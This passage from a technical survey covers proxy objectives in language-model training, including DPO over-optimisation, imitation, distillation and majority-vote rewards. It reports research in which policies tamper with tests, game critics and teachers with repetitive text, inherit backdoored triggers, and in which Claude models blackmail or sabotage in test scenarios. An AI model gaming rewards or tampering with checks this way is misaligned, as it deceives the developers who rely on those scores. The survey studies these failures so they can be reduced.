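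Later work found that displacement persists. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of chosen responses also falls on test data. In one experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability during the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. The paper proposes a loss that pulls a response's probability back towards its starting value more strongly the further it falls.

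However, displacement can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses before DPO, so almost any change will make those particular responses less likely. If their likelihood falls, it is worth sampling from the policy to see which responses have replaced them.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The original DPO paper left open whether policies trained with DPO could over-optimise. A year later, Rafailov and mostly new co-authors tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

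Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as Gao and colleagues had found with separate reward models. When β was low enough for the policy to move far from its starting point, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined as the divergence kept rising. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest was more resistant.

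For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) constructed an extreme case of this mismatch. They trained a model on pairs of routes through a network, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the model wrote no correct routes itself.

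Length accounted for part of the problem in the Pythia experiments, especially in the smallest model. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not stop over-optimisation. Length also explained more of the implicit reward when the KL budget was small, so keeping the policy close to its starting point did not remove the length bias.

These models are small by current standards, and GPT-4's judgements are an imperfect reference measure, but later studies describe the same problem. For example, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can lead to overlong answers with meaningless repetition.

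*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the decline to a weakness in DPO's KL control. RLHF's KL penalty applies to whatever the current policy generates, whereas DPO measures probabilities only on the fixed pairs. In the example above, the loss does not include the 0.145 of probability that moved elsewhere. The paper shows that DPO's loss approximates a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to the starting model.

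### Repairs to the loss

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so training always favours a larger margin. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a label is wrong, training can push the implicit reward of the worse response up without limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead minimises (m − 1)², which penalises margins both above and below 1.

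In the Pythia experiments, IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO, and the largest model showed little or none. But a margin of 1 is a weak limit when β is small. At β = 0.1, it requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold. IPO also depends only on the difference between the two responses, so both can become less likely. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too in the one-word experiments.

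Nguyen and colleagues kept DPO's loss but weighted each pair differently. They divide each response's current probability by its probability at the start of training, then multiply the pair's loss by both ratios. For policy A, this weight is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the pair has almost no further influence. The method clips the weights because they can vary widely. It reduced over-optimisation most clearly when β was small, and it did so without sampling new responses.

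χPO, from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, comes with a proof. Writing z for π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), it replaces log z in the DPO margin with z + log z. Making a response 100 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 4.6β in DPO but by about 104β in χPO. The policy therefore needs much stronger support from the comparisons before it concentrates on rare responses. Huang and colleagues proved that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They also proved that adding an imitation term to DPO does not give this guarantee in general. Their proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so it offers no protection against labellers who consistently approve of the wrong thing.

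DPO may fail even with correct labels and unlimited data, because its derivation assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, while a real model's parameters restrict it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the first's probability. With β = 2, the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If most of the comparisons had been between the first two responses, training would have moved the policy in the right direction.

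Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers account for reward differences that the policy cannot represent, under a constraint meant to preserve the policy that RLHF would produce. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. This is evidence that AuxDPO transfers better to another task, but it doesn't test whether the policy exploits bias in the labels.

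### Online versions bring the grader back

Online DPO collects new comparisons during training to address the lack of coverage. The current policy writes several responses, a grader picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair. Iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds. Both can correct faults that appear only after the policy has changed, but in most versions the grader is a learned reward model, which the policy can again learn to exploit.

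In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied how much the separate reward model contributes to iterative DPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policies with offline and iterative DPO, starting from the same comparisons. The separate reward model ranked new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. They concluded that both the separate reward model and the fresh samples contribute to the advantage of iterative training.

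Razin and colleagues suggest that an implicit reward often performs worse than a separate reward model on paraphrases and translations because it depends more heavily on the exact words of a response. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did as well or better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a compromise called DP3O. It trains a separate reward model, uses it to estimate how strongly people would prefer one response in each original pair, and includes those probabilities in the DPO loss. The policy generates no new responses during training. The table shows average win rates against the starting model's responses and the dataset's chosen responses:

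| Method | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With correct labels, iterative DPO did best. When 45% of the labels were wrong, its win rate dropped in every round, because each round trained on the output of a bad reward model. Real labels are rarely that noisy, but the drop shows how using a grader during training can compound an error that offline training would use only once.

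A weak grader can also make offline training the better choice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label preferences for a stronger one. Its method worked consistently better offline, where the responses resembled those the small model had been trained to judge.

Online training does not always lead to visible gaming. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent sign of gaming over repeated rounds of DPO with improved responses. The evidence was that scores on arithmetic, general knowledge and truthfulness benchmarks stayed largely stable, but this does not rule out padding or flattery in ordinary conversation.

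Some developers use offline DPO as a first stage before online reinforcement learning. A cautious first stage, with a large β, may make the second one less safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training of reasoning models amplified reward hacking once online training began.

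## Training on demonstrations, reference answers and documents

DPO still needs people to compare responses, whereas generative criteria need only text for the policy to reproduce or predict. The target is therefore only as good as that text and the method used to measure how closely the policy's output resembles it.

### Imitating demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations was the first stage of InstructGPT. It minimises

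loss = − average over demonstrations of log π(y | x)

where y is the demonstrator's response to prompt x. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence of the demonstrators from the policy. It is lowest when the policy gives each response exactly as often as the demonstrators do, so the proxy is resemblance to them, mistakes included.

If 10% of demonstrations tamper with a test, a perfect imitator tampers 10% of the time, and its loss on this choice is 0.33 nats. A policy that tampered 96% of the time would have a loss of 2.90 nats. Imitation therefore keeps a fault about as frequent as it is in the data. Khalifa and colleagues found that a grader that accepts tampering can push the rate towards 100%.

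However, a model can resemble its demonstrators without matching their ability. *Right in the Right Way* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human bug fixes. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were not much more likely to work. The demonstrations show the size of each edit directly but leave the reason it works implicit.

In the same study, SFT on human stories made a Llama model's stories worse. They lost coherence and fell into loops. During SFT, the model continues human text, but in use it continues its own, so one mistake can leave it continuing text unlike its training data and lead to more mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, about 37% of its 100-step responses stay on course.

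### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Most demonstrations contain an answer but not the reasoning behind it. To train the reasoning, developers can let the policy write its own, z, and then compute how likely the policy finds the reference answer a*:

reward = π(a* | x, z)

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this reward. If the reference answer has a probability of 60% after one line of reasoning and 20% after another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. On average, this equals sampling an answer and giving a reward of 1 for an exact match, but with less noise. As a proxy, the reward favors whatever makes the reference wording probable, so reasoning with a false step gets full credit if it leads to the same words, and sound reasoning that leads to a different phrasing gets little.

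*RLPR* (2025) reduces this sensitivity to wording by using the ordinary average of the answer's token probabilities. Suppose a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, because the policy would have used a synonym for the last word. The average is 0.68, while the geometric mean, which is based on the likelihood of the whole answer, is 0.29.

Long answers cause a different problem because their probabilities are so small. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.80, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.81 makes the answer 12 times as likely, but both rewards are still practically zero. The logarithms of these rewards, −44.6 and −42.1, are easy to tell apart.

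*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short mathematical answers and on long answers that no program could check. Only log-probability rewards worked in both settings. They did at least as well as ordinary answer checks on short answers but only matched SFT on long ones, where the policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Each update both reinforces useful reasoning and directly raises the reference answer's probability, as SFT does, so a policy that has stopped reasoning is only imitating the reference answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning with length rewards and KL penalties, but performance fell.

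Small details of the formula can create new ways to score well. *NOVER* (2025) ranks responses by the perplexity of the reference answer, where lower perplexity means a likelier answer, and divides the exponent by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning. If the answer's average log-probability per token is −1, its adjusted perplexity is 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. The longer response ranks higher although the answer is no likelier. *NOVER* adds a bonus for responses that have both lower perplexity and shorter reasoning than others, but neither response in this example would earn it. The method still did well in practice, averaging 47.3% over seven tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.9% for SFT.

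A reward for the likelihood of the policy's own text is much easier to game than one for the likelihood of a reference answer, which the policy cannot rewrite. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gave a bonus to responses that passed a check and to which the starting model assigned high probability. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

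### Adversarial imitation

A likelihood depends on exact wording, whereas adversarial imitation uses a learned model to compare whole responses. Developers train this model, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses, and they reward the policy for responses that the discriminator misclassifies as demonstrations. The discriminator is itself a learned grader, so the policy can exploit its errors. Unlike a fixed reward model, it keeps training on the policy's latest responses, which can correct an error after the policy has begun to exploit it.

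*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained one Qwen2.5 model as both policy and critic. The critic read an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, then picked out the expert's or declared a tie. In the mathematics runs, the critic's reward was 1 for a correct pick, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so declaring a tie had the highest expected reward when the chance of a correct pick was below 55%. The policy's reward was 1 if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

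The table shows the share of problems solved on two mathematical tasks and the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human original. In Countdown, the solver must write an expression equal to 24. DeepMath is a set of general math problems.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B model) | Poetry (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
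| Likelihood of reference answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial imitation | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Answer checks | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The comparison probably favors adversarial imitation. One of the two reference-likelihood rewards gave the same minimum value to any answer with a log-probability below −10. Almost every poem would get that value, leaving nothing to learn from. The table shows the better of the two rewards. Cai and colleagues also kept each method's checkpoint with the best validation score, which would hide any later decline. On the mathematical tasks, choosing that checkpoint required the answer checks that adversarial imitation is meant to replace.

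The policy learned to game the critic. In early versions, it cycled through patterns that the critic wrongly rewarded for a while, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward swung widely, and eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie. The remedy was to draw half of the critic's comparisons from a store of the policy's past answers. Without this store, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% of DeepMath problems, no better than SFT, compared with 41.3% with it. Rewards on the poetry task oscillated even with the store.

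**Adding a discriminator to a check.** *Right in the Right Way* supplements tests with a discriminator. If a response passes the tests, its reward is D, the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote it. Otherwise, its reward is zero.

This can discourage a trick that becomes too common. For an ideal discriminator that sees a single feature,

D = h / (h + m)

where h is the share of demonstrations with the feature and m is its share of the policy's passing responses. The researchers tested the method on *Countdown-Code*, the puzzle whose tests the policy can edit, using demonstrations from o4-mini of which 10% tampered. If 96% of the policy's passing responses tampered, D would be 0.10/1.06, or 0.09, for tampering and 0.90/0.94, or 0.96, for an honest solution. Honest solutions would then earn about ten times as much. If the policy tampered in only 10% of passing responses,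 both kinds would earn 0.5 and the pressure would disappear.

In the experiment, tampering rose briefly around step 30, then fell. The trained policy earned undeserved reward on about 1% of responses and solved about 60% of puzzles, up from 20%. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same SFT model led to tampering in more than 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty. The protection depended on most demonstrations being honest. If most had shown tampering, the discriminator would have favoured it.

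The method also helped with style. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while edits stayed small, whereas training on tests alone led the model to rewrite whole functions. In story writing, a language model's preference replaced the tests. More than half the stories from ordinary reinforcement learning had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. The discriminator kept the mix of tones closer to that of human stories, though the language model preferred the results slightly less. The discriminator worked better with summaries of the stories than with the full text. When given the full text, it relied on length and made the policy's response lengths fluctuate. But a discriminator given only summaries cannot penalise faults that the summaries leave out.

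### Distillation from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. These give the student more information than a written answer would, but the teacher is now the proxy for the intended behaviour. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the behaviour the teacher was meant to represent.

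To measure this, the researchers needed a case where the right behaviour was known, so they used a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model, the oracle, to define it. An 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student first learned from the oracle's responses to 25,000 summarisation prompts. The student then learned from the teacher on 200,000 prompts, with 50 passes through the data. On held-out prompts, the researchers tracked the KL divergence between student and teacher as the proxy, and between student and oracle as the reference measure.

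The student first learned from a fixed set of responses, one per prompt. It kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. This was not ordinary overfitting, because the student also kept getting closer to the teacher on held-out prompts. No harm appeared in the first one to three passes. When either the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every pass, no teacher hacking appeared in any of the 50 passes.

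Variety in the data explains much of the difference between fresh and stored responses. Storing two or three responses per prompt reduced hacking. Using fewer prompts with more responses to each, for the same total number of responses, made hacking worse, although the training loss and the distance to the teacher were almost the same. A log-log plot of the distance to the teacher showed a warning sign that didn't require an oracle. The plot was a straight line with fresh responses, but with stored responses it left that line as hacking began.

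Fresh responses cannot correct the teacher's errors, because a student that matches its teacher perfectly makes the same errors. On some tasks in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), teachers gave a wrong solution a higher likelihood than a correct one more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this error rate by only a few percentage points.

When the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies only the probabilities, the student can also raise agreement by writing text on which the two models easily agree. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), students working on mathematics fell into loops, in one case repeating "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. Fresh data prevents the teacher hacking that Tiapkin and colleagues found with stored responses, but it does not stop a student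 from raising agreement this way. They did not see teacher hacking with student-written responses, but their models were small and their tasks did not include long mathematical reasoning.

A student can also pick up behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a teacher that behaved harmfully only when a prompt contained a trigger. A clean student learned the same behaviour but became better at refusing harmful prompts without the trigger. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the teacher and put triggers in the distillation prompts, so the result does not show that this happens by accident.

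### Documents that describe intended conduct

Demonstrations show a model what to do in particular cases. Developers can also train a model on text that explains how it should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on Anthropic's Claude models. The main evaluation uses fictional scenarios in which the model can achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time on average.

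| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second row showed the desired action, but training on these responses helped only a little. For the next row, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions that drew out ethical reasoning, then removed them before training. The advice data is the strongest evidence that the model learned something general, because in that data a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude also rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of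 Claude's intended values and character. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

The team then trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, followed by ordinary chat data. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in the best case. These runs had a different starting point, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as chat.

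A model trained on documents may learn to recite them without acting on them. Experimental models that recalled the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test, which suggests they had learned more than the text. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the training environments in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show that the benefits would survive training on a target that rewards misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make reward hacking less likely in environments that encourage it. Later sections discuss documents meant to limit the harm from reward hacking or to change a model's beliefs about its grader.

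### Doing without reward

The main safety argument for imitation, as for offline DPO, is that the policy never receives a score for its own responses, so training does not search for high scores. The argument also applies to training on documents and to distillation from stored responses, but not to reference-likelihood rewards or adversarial imitation. Those two methods use text from a source, but they still reinforce whichever of the policy's responses score well.

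The usual objection is that a model trained this way can only be as capable as its source allows. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, SFT slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on DeepMath problems, while training on answer checks raised it by 22 points. Developers therefore usually add reinforcement learning, which can remove the protection against gaming. The *Countdown-Code* model that tampered in more than 96% of its responses had started from SFT on mostly honest demonstrations.

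A proposal for reward-free agents would avoid this last step. A model would learn to predict text and then to answer questions, including questions about the future that only later events can settle. This could let it learn more than its human sources know. To act, the agent would describe its situation and goals, ask the model which action people will judge best in hindsight, and take that action. The argument for safety is that supervised training only adjusts the model to match recorded answers, so it does not encourage the model to influence the world.

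The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and its target, like a learned reward model, is still a proxy that predicts human approval. An action that deceived the judges could therefore count as the best one. If the agent generated many possible actions and chose the one with the highest predicted approval, it would again be searching for high scores.

Supporters would need to show that the model does not favour predictions that make themselves true. This is hard to test. Suppose it must forecast whether a shop will sell out of umbrellas. If it says yes, customers will rush to buy them and the shop will certainly sell out. If it says no, the chance is 25%. If the model expects to say yes with probability p, the chance of selling out is

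p + 0.25(1 − p)

which is above one half whenever p is above one third. A model with no goals would then say yes, and so would one that wanted to make its forecast come true. A useful test would have to establish what the model expected its own answer to be.

The agent would also have to perform as well as reinforcement learning on the same tasks, as judged by a reference measure. Under the proposal, it would do this by learning continually from experience and focusing that learning on the decision at hand, both of which would have to work without reward.

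## Using the model's own agreement and confidence

Some developers train on prompts alone, without known answers to check against or text to imitate. They base the reward on how often the policy's samples agree, how confident it is in them, or how consistent its judgements are with each other. These targets all rely on the assumption that a model is more consistent and more confident when it is right.

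### Majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. The policy writes many responses to a problem, a program extracts their final answers, and the most common answer, m, stands in for the correct one. The reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if the answer in y equals m, and 0 otherwise

Each vote used 64 sampled responses, 32 of which were then used for training with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on the AIME 2024 competition problems, without their answers, improved its score on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method lowered its score from 29.1% to 27.7%. Some of the gains may have little to do with the vote, since Qwen models can also improve under random rewards.

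Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy samples five responses. If each is right with probability 0.6, the chance that the majority is right is

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Suppose a model gives five independent responses to a question with two possible answers, and each response earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. If each response is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68, and a right response earns 0.82 on average while a wrong one earns 0.52. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability only 0.32, and a wrong response earns 0.82 on average while a right one earns 0.52. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often.

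Taking more samples makes the vote steadier but doesn't change which answer the model is most likely to give. With 25 samples, the majority is right 85% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error from sampling shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but the error remains when the model's most likely answer is wrong. The paper's method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. It can't correct a model that is confidently wrong, because it can't tell a decisive wrong vote from a decisive right one without outside information.

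When a problem has many possible answers, a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right answer for only 37% of problems, but 92% of individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received no reward. Zuo and colleagues give this as a reason why the method works on hard problems.

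However, the 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose eight responses contain one correct answer, two copies of the same wrong answer and five other wrong answers. Five of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO gives each of the two copies an advantage of 1.73 and gives the correct response −0.58.

### Confidence

A vote requires final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward needs only the policy's probabilities, so developers can use it on open-ended text. One version rewards low entropy:

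r(x, y) = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ p log p

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and Hₜ is the entropy of the policy's distribution over every token it could have written at position t. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.33 nats, so the reward is higher. A related measure, self-certainty, rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform.

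Text can be easy to predict without being correct, and each formula rewards a different kind of predictable text. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five such rewards. Those based on average entropy led to repetition. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Majority vote and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

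### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the starting policy, concentrating its probability on what it already prefers. For majority vote, this follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. If p is the probability of the leading answer, optimising fully against one vote changes it to

p′ = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

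With β at 0.5, the winning answer's probability rises from 60% to 92%. The next vote uses the new policy, so a second round raises it to 99%. They prove that the probability converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its probability. Actual training takes one gradient step per vote, so it moves more slowly.

The proof measures the KL penalty from the latest policy rather than the original one. By the same formula, a penalty tied to the original policy would hold the probability at 92%. In the experiments, though, tuning the KL penalty and other settings mostly affected only when performance fell.

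To observe sharpening directly, the researchers trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Why larger problem sets are riskier

He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 problems, using majority vote as the reward. At first, this matched or beat training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Even with the most stable combination of settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

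The researchers trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training remained stable on sets of up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. Across three random seeds, training collapsed every time with 512 problems and never with 32.

Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two separate competition benchmarks improved. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. The improvement can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems, so it is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the majority vote.

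Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for the effect of set size. Suppose there are N problems, each with the possible answers "yes" and "no", and the log-odds of "yes" on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, v is a bias that affects every problem, and λ sets its strength. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. In one pass through the N problems, each uᵢ gets one update and v gets N.

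With three samples per vote, the average push towards "yes" on a problem where the policy says "yes" with probability p is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose the policy says "yes" 60% of the time on half the problems and 40% of the time on the other half. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in v. If sampling noise shifts these probabilities to 65% and 45%, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. Their average is now positive, so the bias towards "yes" grows. If the policy had started at 90% and 10%, a similar shift would have produced a net push back towards balance. The net push switches from increasing the bias to correcting it at starting probabilities of about 79% and 21%.

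Whether a run collapses depends on a race. Each problem becomes more confident at a rate proportional to 1/N, while the shared bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger set keeps problems undecided for longer, which gives the bias more time to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately

ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F_max/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial accidental bias, F₀ is the push at the starting level of confidence and F_max is the largest possible push. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

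In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the vote reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the policy gave every problem the same answer. The threshold is close to He and colleagues', but that means little because Ding chose the value of λ.

A better test used a small transformer trained on its own votes about which of two sums of digits was larger. A version designed to have no shared bias never collapsed, but restoring a shared bias made it collapse. Li and colleagues found a similar spread between prompts in their experiment on shared mistakes when the grader was fixed.

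Forecasts based on the transformer's state before training were less successful. They were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding also tried giving the network a bonus for using both answers equally often. This stopped it from repeating one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a balanced pattern unrelated to the task. The theory has not yet been tested on a pretrained language model.

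### Removing the wrong labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using correct answers, majority-vote labels, and majority-vote labels with every wrongly labelled problem removed. Training on all the majority-vote labels improved performance at first, but performance then dropped sharply. It stayed stable when the wrongly labelled problems were removed. The voted labels were already becoming less accurate before performance dropped, which suggests a loop in which wrong votes make the policy worse and a worse policy produces more wrong votes.

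This fits Ding's account, because a growing shared bias would make more votes wrong, and removing the wrong votes would interrupt its growth. But the removal also left fewer problems to train on, so the experiment does not separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of a smaller training set.

Removing every wrong label requires knowing every answer, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical method. A developer could instead obtain correct answers for some problems. In the same study, doing this for randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse. Choosing the problems whose correct answers would most change the GRPO advantages worked better. Since computing that change requires the correct answer, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the change. With correct answers for 20% of problems, this method consistently beat plain majority voting.

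*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round. It uses an external tool to correct the vote.

### Coherence among judgements

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for agreement across a whole dataset. The task is to label claims as true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is better than response B". The algorithm searches for the set of labels D that maximises

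U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

where α balances the two terms. The first term, mutual predictability, is high if the model can guess each label from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates it to the probability of the whole set of labels. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs contradictions. Developers can fine-tune a model on the finished labels or use them to train a reward model.

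Labels chosen only for predictability have a trivial solution, which is to give every claim the same label. If 100 claims are all labelled "true" and the model guesses each label with 99% confidence, the log probabilities sum to −1.0. A correct labelling that the model guesses with 90% confidence scores lower, at −10.5. The contradiction rule is meant to exclude the trivial solution, because two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be true. Without this rule, labels for comparisons of chat responses almost always collapsed to a single value.

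Fine-tuning on ICM labels gave 77.0% accuracy at judging mathematical solutions, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. On chat comparisons, it gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for crowdworkers' labels. Anthropic's team also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This method replaces the human labels but still uses a learned reward model for training, and the assistants' scores came from another reward model.

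Later work makes these results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fed a model's predictions back to it as examples and enforced consistency. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement available from correct labels. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added roughly ten more points, but the simple methods they tested mostly added nothing or fell to near chance. When they ran ICM on chat comparisons, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for one of the original benchmarks, TruthfulQA, used the correct labels.

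Coherent labels can also describe the wrong concept. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem matched that rule. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added notes to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually accurate, the labels from nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than truth. They tested the cheaper feedback method instead of ICM. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers use these methods where they have no correct labels for comparison.

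### Contests between models

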